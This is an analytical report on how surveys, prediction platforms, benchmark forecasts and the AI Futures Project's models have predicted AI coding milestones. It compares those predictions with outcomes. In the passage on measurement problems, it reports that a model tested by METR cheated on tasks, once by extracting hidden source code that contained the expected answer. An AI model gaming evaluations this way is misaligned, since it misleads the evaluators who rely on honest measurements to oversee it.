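**Patching a flaw.** DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The competing systems worked without human help on widely used open-source software. According to DARPA, they found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. Their developers had spent two years building them for this purpose, which is much more preparation than a one-sentence instruction. This is a reason not to call the task easy, but the survey's definition of feasible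 allows a laboratory up to a year of work.

**Building a payment website.** Coding agents can probably do this. They routinely build small websites, and payment companies supply ready-made components for the riskiest part. METR's estimates of the task length at which agents succeed half the time now reach 16 hours, and a skilled developer could probably build a simple shop in that time. But a 50% success rate is too low for a site where failures could lose customers' money, and there is no agreed security test for deciding whether agents have reached this milestone.

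**Fine-tuning a language model.** *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on a single processor to improve small open models on chosen benchmarks. The agents raised the scores well above the starting point, but not to the level of the versions tuned by the models' developers. This result comfortably meets the milestone, which requires only some improvement on one measure.

**Replicating a paper.** In April 2025, OpenAI's *PaperBench* tested whether agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21%, while people with or working towards PhDs reached 41% on a smaller set of papers in 48 hours. Those agents are several model generations old. The test is also harder than the survey milestone, which refers to the ML Reproducibility Challenge, where entrants may reuse the original code. A current agent could probably replicate many papers if given their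 code, but respondents in 2023 may have had in mind either this or the harder task of rebuilding everything from the text.

**Doing and writing up a study.** The most useful evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

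Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when a machine answers their own question. In a more favourable result from 2025, reviewers for a workshop at the ICLR conference scored one of three machine-written papers submitted by the company Sakana AI highly enough for acceptance. But workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and the company chose which papers to submit. The observations of Kirgis and colleagues fit the rest of the table. Machines have met the milestones that are mainly engineering with a clear test of success, but not yet those that require judging what is worth doing or whether a result is convincing.

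### The Metaculus question

Forecasters on Metaculus also predicted a date that was too late. The question *When will programs write programs for us?* opened on 31 December 2016, and 170 people had made forecasts by the time it closed at the start of 2020. Their median date was 16 November 2026, with a 25% chance of a date before 27 March 2023 and a 25% chance of one after July 2032. The question resolved as 7 July 2021, more than five years before the median and twenty months before the March 2023 date.

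Chen and colleagues posted the Codex paper on 7 July 2021, so Codex very probably settled the question. The question's title would cover anything from finishing a single function to building an application. If Codex did settle it, the standard must have been near the easy end of that range, and the result is little evidence of how well the same people would have forecast larger projects.

The Metaculus median is close to the one in the 2016 survey, where the typical respondent gave the Python milestone an even chance of being reached by 2026. Both groups seem to have made the same mistake, but perhaps not independently. AI Impacts and its colleagues published the survey results in 2017, so people on Metaculus had more than two years to read them before the question closed.

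How wrong was the Metaculus forecast? A constant chance of the event each year matches its quartiles to within about fifteen months. Forecasting closed about 1.5 years before the event, and the median was then 6.9 years away, so the implied probability of an arrival by July 2021 was roughly:

$$1 - 2^{-1.5/6.9} \approx 14\%$$

An event with a 14% chance happens about one time in seven. If none of the events that forecasters gave such a chance ever happened, their probabilities would be too high. The survey respondents gave a similar answer. Levermore reports that they typically gave the Python milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, or around 20% within five years if the probability rises steadily.

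The early arrival counts against both forecasts but doesn't refute either. Suppose another forecaster had given a 50% chance of arrival by July 2021. The outcome was 3.6 times as likely on that forecast as on the Metaculus one, so anyone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the other forecaster by 3.6 to 1. This is a modest shift, since a single question can discredit only a forecaster who was nearly certain and wrong.

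Metaculus gives the community a positive score of 9.3 on this question, meaning that it did somewhat better than a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the question's whole scale. Although the community was off by five years, it put enough probability on early dates to avoid a heavy penalty.

In another programming question on the platform, RyanBeck's (2024) *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?*, 489 forecasters gave a probability of 1%, and no AI won. In December 2023 DeepMind had estimated that AlphaCode 2, AlphaCode's successor, did better than 85% of Codeforces participants, but first place within a year was still a lot to expect, so forecasters had good reason to be sceptical. A single outcome doesn't show whether a forecast probability was right, and this applies to the 14% before the early arrival in 2021 as well as to the 1% here.

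LordNPython (2023) asked when a free and public AI would write working programs of at least 50,000 lines. The median forecast from 38 people was 28 July 2026, but Metaculus annulled the question in June 2024, so the forecasts won't be scored. The Bun port happened in 2026 and was more than ten times the required length, but a judge would still have had to decide whether porting a program counts as writing one.

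### What many milestones show together

With many milestones, we can check whether forecasters' probabilities match how often the events happen. If they do, about a tenth of the events given a 10% chance should occur, and about half of those given a 50% chance. Milestones should also arrive earlier than expected about as often as later, unless the forecasters are biased in one direction.

Zhang and colleagues added up respondents' probabilities that each milestone would be met by 1 January 2022 and compared the totals with the number met. The 2016 forecasts implied that 3.92 milestones would be met (95% interval 1 to 7), and two were. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65 (interval 0 to 4), and one was met. Neither difference is statistically significant.

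This is a weak test, because any count from 1 to 7 would have been consistent with the 2016 forecasts. It also doesn't account for which milestones machines met, so a forecast can get the total about right and still be far out on the individual tasks. The two they met were beating top players at poker, in July 2019, and beating the human benchmark across Atari games, in March 2020. The poker result came two years before its median date in the 2016 forecasts, and the Atari result came more than thirteen years before its own. Even in late 2019, about five months before the Atari result was announced, respondents gave a median of 2024 for it.

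The total also depends heavily on who judges. Scott Alexander's 2023 magazine essay *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the same 2016 milestones and dated four of them to 2021 or earlier: poker, grouping images of unfamiliar objects, building a 3D model from a video, and writing Python code. That total almost exactly matches the 3.92 that Zhang and colleagues calculated, but poker is the only milestone on both lists. Alexander doesn't count the Atari result, and Zhang and colleagues don't count Python, although they thought several language tasks might already be feasible but untested.

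Levermore carried out a fuller check in February 2023, about six and a half years after the 2016 survey. He judged that machines had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The forecasts implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Multiplying every expected wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. On this evidence, researchers in 2016 were not clearly too optimistic or too pessimistic about the tasks as a whole.

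But a score of 0.21 isn't impressive, because someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be met could have matched it by giving every task a 31% chance. Nobody knew that in 2016, so the experts deserve credit for getting the total right, but their probabilities did little to identify which tasks would be met. They gave seven tasks at least a 50% but less than a 90% chance of being met by then, and three were. They gave 24 tasks less than a 50% chance, and six were.

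Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, and the shuffled version scored 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. However, he used only one random shuffle, and an average one would have scored about 0.27 on his figures, so the advantage is smaller than it looks. He also raised probabilities below 10% to 10% and rounded the rest down to 10%, 50% or 90%. A 45% forecast therefore counted as 10%, which probably makes the experts look worse. In his view, AI progressed faster than they expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

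His result also depends on borderline cases. He at first rejected the milestone about writing a good high-school history essay, then accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot probably met it. Bing came out just after his cut-off, but including it would raise the number of tasks met to 11 and worsen the experts' Brier score to 0.24, which would remove most of their lead over someone who answers 50% to everything.

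Alexander's review of the 2016 forecasts is more enthusiastic. He calls their accuracy "mind-boggling" and counts six median dates that were too early and six that were too late. His table also has six that were too late, but seems to have seven or eight that were too early, depending on how one treats a miss of half a year. The two kinds of error still roughly balance.

Alexander adds that only one task, beating people at Angry Birds, was still unmet after its 90% date. But by Levermore's figures, only three tasks had reached their 90% dates when Alexander wrote, so the experts were right about two out of three.

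The same essay is scathing about the 2022 round. Alexander finds nine events that came earlier than the 2022 forecasts and none that came later. For Python code, respondents typically said 2025, four years after his date for the event itself. (He seems to use only the answers in the fixed-probabilities framing, which would explain why his date is earlier than the 2027 that people often quote for that round.)

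He found nine milestones that arrived earlier than forecast and none that arrived later, mostly because of when he looked. The earliest median date in his table for 2022 is 2024, and he was writing in 2023, so no milestone could yet have been late. His other finding is harder to dismiss, because eight of the nine arrived before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance. If all 32 tasks had a 10% chance of being met by then, we would expect about three to have been met.

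Yet the nine events amount to fewer than nine separate surprises. By his own dating, machines had already managed three of them before the survey began. Those three show that respondents didn't know about recent results, or read the questions more strictly than he does, but they aren't failed predictions. He credits five of the other six to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months after the survey. Judging by the waits he lists, those five include sorting long lists, which Levermore had credited to a different kind of system.

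The 2022 forecasts did poorly largely because one event, the arrival of a capable chatbot, counts five times. The same problem weakens the favourable verdict on the 2016 forecasts, which would have looked too optimistic if ChatGPT had come out a year later. Because one event can settle several milestones, the 32 milestones provide much less information than the same number of independent events would.

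Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions about when something would happen in AI, including those that hadn't resolved. By this count, forecasters had expected slightly too much progress. They had thought 11 of the questions at least 25% likely to resolve by then. Taking the middle of each probability range, about seven of those 11 should have resolved, but only four had. Counting only resolved questions would suggest instead that forecasters are far too cautious, because it favors early arrivals. Seven of the 41 questions had resolved, six of them early.

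Forecasters also expected too much on Dillon's yes-or-no questions, predicting that about 17 of 41 developments would occur when 11 did. He calculates a 2.5% chance of so few occurring if the probabilities were right and the questions independent. He gives this little weight because the questions aren't independent and most covered only a few months. Still, it helps balance the Codex result, which comes from the same platform and would give the opposite impression on its own.

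Machines have done two of the five programming tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023, patching a flaw and fine-tuning a model. Fine-tuning came no later than 2026, against a median forecast of 2028 or earlier. Researchers in 2023 may have been too cautious about programming, but these two results are not enough to show it. The median forecasts for replicating a paper and for doing a study are 2035 and 2042, so those could only have been proved wrong by now if machines had done the tasks much earlier than forecast. Building a payment website will be among the first of the five tasks to show whether a forecast was too early or too late, if somebody decides in advance how secure the site has to be.

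## Forecasts of coding test scores and task lengths

People can argue for years about whether a machine has met a milestone, as they have about the Python question. Forecasters can avoid most of these arguments by predicting the score on a specific test on a specific date. If they predict in January what the best score on SWE-bench Verified will be on 31 December, anyone can look up the result within a year and see how much too high or too low each forecast was.

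A forecast of a test score is only as informative as the test. Scores stop rising as models approach the maximum, the grading on some problems rejects correct answers, and solutions can leak into training data. Forecasters have predicted coding scores reasonably well so far, more often too low than too high, but when a forecast misses, it can be hard to tell whether the test was at fault.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

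AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to general readers, ran a survey around the start of 2025 asking people to forecast several test scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that most of the 421 participants came through X or AI Digest's newsletter, and that 73% claimed some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. The participants were unusually bullish. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, while the median date in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 2047.

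| Test | What models have to do | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 matches human experts | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve real issues in Python projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
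| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 71.7% by the time many respondents answered. From that score, they expected a gain of 16 points, but models gained 9. Some respondents had argued that coding suits models trained to reason at length, and others that companies work hard to do well on this test.

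Epoch AI found these arguments sound and the shortfall puzzling. It thought only 5% to 10% of the test's problems were flawed, so it doubted that flawed problems had held scores down. OpenAI's later audit implies that about 16% were flawed, which would limit a model that hadn't memorised any answers to around 84%, not far above the actual result. The forecasters may therefore have been roughly right about the models' abilities but expected the test to allow higher scores than it did. Anyone forecasting scores on this test also had to guess how many answers models would memorise.

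The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because skill at these tasks suggests that a model could help with real attacks. That guess was wrong, but it was reasonable to consider, because the best published score depends partly on what companies choose to publish.

Even the close forecasts are less precise than they look. The RE-Bench result is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and two strong, untested rivals might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the test that settled the question differed slightly from the one forecasters had read about. For FrontierMath, survey respondents read that o3 had scored about 24%, OpenAI's own figure, but the result came from Epoch AI, whose measurements are often lower.

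Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result, and between 127 and 149 people did so for each test. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench, and an average of 81% over the five tests. That average is almost exactly the 80% expected if respondents were well calibrated, although five outcomes are too few to prove much. The same people did worse on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, the result was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the ranges contained it.

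These results also did little to settle when HLMI will arrive. People who expected it by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is decades away because they believe tests leave out most of what makes work difficult. Epoch AI describes this belief as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Erdil therefore has less reason than Lifland to change his forecast for HLMI when a score is higher than he expected.

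AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026. Its subjects include benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI helps people with their work, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The organisers can only settle those questions after the year ends.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

AI Digest's respondents were mostly enthusiasts who had chosen to take part. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and the general public the same questions, so their answers can be compared. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, a broader group than the conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys.

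The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, many of whom were especially engaged participants in previous research. The institute weights the public's answers to represent the US population, but this probably can't remove the effect of these participants' unusual interest in such questions.

The institute sends out a new set of questions every month. For a date or a score, it typically reports each group's median forecasts for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A few extreme answers barely affect these medians, though they can shift the averages that AI Impacts uses.

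Experts also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in expert forecasts comes from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If variation here means variance, the combined distribution would still be about 70% as wide even with all the experts agreeing on a central forecast.

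Some of the panel's questions are less concrete than those about test scores, and much easier to misread. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* says that a report on the panel described one result as the probability experts gave to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what percentage of panellists in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid. An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and expects everyone to agree afterwards about whether it happened, could reasonably answer either 0%, the most likely percentage, or 25%, the probability-weighted average.

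### Hard programming contest problems

In November and December 2025 the institute asked about *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a test of competitive programming. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built it with help from medallists in international contests, to check claims that language models now beat elite human programmers. The test had 584 problems at its launch in June 2025, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*. Without external tools, the best models solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

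The test's designers collect problems from contests before solutions appear online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Scores on a fixed test are easier to compare over time, but its answers leak. Because this test's problems keep changing, it may be harder or easier each quarter.

The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The institute adds that models may score lower on later sets of problems, but that the question will still resolve at 33% or more.

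A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems, which is a reason for caution. At the time of the survey, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Measured in problems solved, experts expected the best model to go from one to about two in 2026 and five by 2030.

With only 15 problems, a model's score depends partly on luck. A model that would solve 14% of such problems in the long run has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. The question also counts the best score among several models, which makes a lucky result more likely. If six models of that standard each attempted a separate set, the chance that at least one would solve five or more problems is about one in four. The experts were probably still too cautious, because GPT-5.2 did far better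 than any earlier model on the list, but their error is likely smaller than the gap between 14% and 33%.

The institute had already found that specialists and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Some of the panel were less cautious about LiveCodeBench Pro, with a quarter of superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030.

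### The length of task a model can complete

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon for the same model. Panellists forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the date by which a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The first two rows below give the medians the institute reported, and the third is calculated from the first.

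| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Date for 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Date for eight-hour tasks if the growth expected in 2026 continued | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The three groups differ by half an hour on the first question and by nine years on the second. Everyone was shown the same horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April, and most people seem to have reasoned that it would roughly double by December. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours means doubling about every seven months. At that rate the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, so their median of 2030 implies that they expected a sharp slowdown.

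Perhaps they did, but many panellists may never have compared their two answers. A question about a year-end score encourages people to extrapolate from the latest one, whereas a question about when AI will do a day's work encourages a broader judgement of what it can do. The mismatch is clearest in the public's answers, where the forecast for 2026 implies a date ten years earlier than the one they gave.

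On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's end-of-year forecast and was within half an hour of the other two forecasts. The forecasts now look too low, but METR had evaluated the model in March, before the survey opened. The 1.5 hours the panellists started from was therefore out of date, and they were partly predicting the release of an existing result.

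Experts and superforecasters could still have forecast a longer time horizon than they did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours would have grown to about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, nearly twice what they forecast. Starting from the May result, the horizon would have passed eight hours before the end of 2026.

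People betting on the same measure were more confident than the panel. Shortly before the institute's survey opened, Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* gave an 86% chance of a three-hour horizon at 80% success during 2026. The panel's medians, all between 3 and 3.5 hours, imply closer to even odds. The market was more accurate, though its traders chose to bet on this question and may have followed METR's work more closely.

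Experienced forecasters also underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in early 2026 by a forecaster who had joined METR, describes software predictions that already felt much too conservative a month after they were made. The longest 50% horizon in January was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Mythos, which METR tested in March, had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, most of the way to the level implied for December.

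Experts and superforecasters give similar answers to most of the panel's questions, and where they differ, experts usually expect more progress. On the eight-hour question, however, superforecasters gave the earlier date. We can't yet say that superforecasters are better at forecasting AI coding ability, because the two groups' forecasts differ by only six minutes on the question that will resolve first.

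### Whether the panel has revised its forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute could have asked about time horizons again in its next wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, just after the Mythos result. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions instead, and its highlights include no coding forecasts. No published revision therefore shows how panellists responded to the result.

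The panel has answered a broader question more than once, about how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, where level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, a sample more than five times the size of the 2019 survey's panel sample.

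The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Many individual forecasts changed much more than these averages did. About a quarter of participants changed theirs by more than one level, with 15% raising them and 11% lowering them.

This is good evidence that the same people came to expect more from AI, because neither a new sample nor a reworded question can explain it. It doesn't show that they changed their forecasts of when machines will write software, since someone could raise their estimate of AI's importance because of its effects on medicine, for example.

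### When the measurement becomes the problem

The main reason to forecast scores was that the questions would resolve clearly, but questions about time horizons are becoming harder to resolve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. Those tasks provide little information about a model that succeeds on nearly all of them. Some of the panel's later dates for eight-hour tasks may reflect doubts about whether METR would have a suitable test in time. One trader in the Manifold market wrote that they would bet on the question having no valid answer.

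Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The measured horizon is higher if such runs count as successes than if they count as failures, so two careful people could resolve the same forecast differently.

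METR released a new version of its chart in November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The longer tasks should raise the ceiling on what the chart can measure, but they also complicate forecasts based on the old version.

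Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which copies a question from AI Digest's 2026 survey, will be resolved with an updated set of tasks if that set is a "clear successor with comparable difficulty" for tasks of the same length. Somebody now has to decide whether the new version qualifies, and the decision could affect the answer, since more open-ended tasks may be harder for a model even when they take a person the same time.

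In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the tests behind these horizons favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and badly overstate what AI does inside companies. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. The objection is serious, but people tend to give better models vaguer and harder work, which would make measured progress look slower than it is.

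METR's new tasks partly address this criticism. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and, Newsroom America reports, found none useful. Deciding what is worth testing is closer to an AI researcher's job than fixing a bug with a known solution is. But the score depends on the opinions of METR's staff, so forecasting it would bring back the kind of dispute that named tests were supposed to avoid.

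## Forecasts of an automated coder built from explicit models

Survey respondents rarely explain their dates, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project publish their formula, its inputs, and a reason for most of those inputs. When their date moves, readers can usually find out what they changed. During 2025, their date for fully automated coding moved several years later, mainly because they corrected and rebuilt their model. In April 2026, it moved about a year and a half earlier, and new measurements explain much more of this change than of the one in 2025.

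### Superhuman coders and automated coders

The project has forecast two coding milestones. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a *superhuman coder* (SC) as an AI system that a company could use to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with 5% of its computing budget. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiments to run.

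An *automated coder* (AC) is a much less demanding milestone. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AIs running on 5% of an AI company's computing power must do as much coding on their own as the company's human coders would without AI. Later updates describe the milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

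For a company with 200 research engineers, a superhuman coder means 6,000 agents, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer, which multiplies out to the output of 180,000 such engineers. An automated coder only has to match the company's 200 existing engineers. People could still be useful after it arrives, since a company might prefer AIs alone to humans alone but do best with both.

The project changed its main milestone from SC to AC in December 2025. AC is easier to reach than SC, so comparing the project's main dates from before and after the change understates how much later the forecast moved.

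### From a time horizon to a date

The simplest version of the forecast extends METR's time horizon until it is long enough for an automated coder. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is:

$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{required horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, which the project counts as 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, or about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take 28 months.

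The table shows how the date changes with other inputs, counting from March 2026, when METR tested the model. It includes the model's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours because the project bases its forecasts on 80% success.

| Current horizon | Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 1 working year | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 16 hours (50% success) | 3 working years | January 2029 | March 2031 |
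| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 1 working year | April 2029 | August 2031 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 3 working years | November 2029 | July 2032 |

All these inputs are defensible, but they produce dates that span four years. The doubling time affects the date most. Four months is roughly the recent rate, and seven months is METR's original estimate for the years since 2019.

The required horizon is the hardest input to justify, because nobody has measured it. In April 2025 Lifland's median was ten working years and Jurkovic's was six working weeks. Lifland's figure allows for the gap between tests and real work. He thought a horizon of six months would be enough on an AI company's own projects, if the people timed for comparison were the best available and had strong incentives. METR's tasks and the people it timed were different, so he required a horizon twenty times as long on METR's scale,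 which adds more than four doublings.

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method starts when AI roughly matches the best humans on RE-Bench's machine-learning problems, and adds up the months of progress, at the 2024 pace, needed to close each remaining gap. Lifland's median was 18 months for handling longer tasks and 3 for larger bodies of code. He allowed 6 months for working from vague instructions without ready-made tests, about 3 for juggling several projects and learning a company's specialised work, 7 for becoming fast and cheap enough, and 5.5 for anything he had missed. The total is about 42 months. For professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, it is about 75 months. They differed most from Lifland on working from vague instructions without ready-made tests, for which they allowed 18 months instead of 6.

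Both methods must also account for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from additional computing. If AI doubles the speed of work on algorithms, total progress becomes 1.5 times as fast, and a doubling that would have taken four months takes 2.7. The seven doublings in the example would take 19 months instead of 28 if this speed-up applied from the start. But the speed-up would grow over time, so the forecasters need a simulation.

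The December 2025 model combines these steps differently. It projects *effective compute*, a measure of training compute adjusted for better algorithms, which grows with the company's hardware, its staff and the coding that AI does for it. The model uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute corresponds to the required horizon, and the automated coder arrives when the company reaches that amount. The forecasters run the model many times with inputs drawn from their ranges of uncertainty, take the median date, and adjust it for what they think the model leaves out.

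### How the dates moved, and why

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

These are the medians after adjustment. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which superhuman coders arrive in 2027. By publication, neither his median nor Eli Lifland's was 2027. In an interview for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his date for general AI to 2028.

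Many newspapers missed this when they covered the December model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes them for comparing the old *most likely* year, 2027, with a new median. Some also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo, because the project's website displayed Lifland's numbers by default. Kokotajlo's median for general AI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Measuring from 2027 instead of 2028 would overstate that revision by a year.

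In May 2025, within about a month of publication, Lifland corrected both methods after suggestions from Peter Johnson. None of the listed changes was a new measurement of what AI could do. The median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Thirteen of those eighteen months came from better accounting for diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement in software takes more research than the last.

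**The new model in December 2025.** With Lifland's median inputs and horizon growth that speeds up over time, the original time-horizon method gave a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI helping with AI research | 2 years later |
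| Updated inputs, mostly about the growth of time horizons | 1 year later |
| Slower expected growth in computing and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting the computing that experiments use | 1 year later |

Only 0.6 years of this came from the 80% horizon growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. According to the project, its views changed more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence.

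One improvement fixed a programming error. Suppose AI currently makes work on algorithms 1.1 times as fast, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The forecasters intended the speed-up halfway to that coder to be 1.87, but their code calculated 3.06. The error had made the median date about nine months too early in the method that adds up gaps.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists two main changes to the inputs. Both men shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an automated coder requires from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

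We can use the simple formula to estimate how much each change matters. From an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, about the best on METR's chart that April, Kokotajlo's old inputs imply a wait of 66 months. The faster doubling time reduces the wait to 48 months, and the lower requirement reduces it to 42. So the lower requirement accounts for about a quarter of the change, or slightly over a third if we apply it first. His published date moved by less than the formula's 24 months, probably because the full model already assumed that later doublings would be quicker.

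The doubling time was shorter partly because newly tested models had stayed on the steep trend that began in 2024. METR had also revised its set of tasks, and the forecasters had re-examined older results.

The cut in the required horizon from three years to one was a change of judgement prompted by evidence. If a model with a horizon of about an hour is more useful than expected, a shorter horizon may be enough to replace engineers. But this risks counting the same evidence more than once, because Opus 4.6 raised the latest data point, supported a faster doubling time and lowered the required horizon, each of which makes the forecast date earlier.

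**The August 2026 update.** In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe their dates as slightly earlier but not much changed. The method changed more. They call the reliance on time horizons a huge weakness, because it's unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added two other ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

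The uplift method, which they weight most heavily, assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. (Subtracting one leaves only the part of the speed that AI adds.) Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when an automated coder arrives:

$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

That gives May 2028. The requirement affects the date less here than it does with time horizons, since raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. Today's uplift has a larger effect. A value of 1.04, which is the bottom of the range from a METR study and roughly the lowest Kokotajlo considers plausible, would move the date to 2030.

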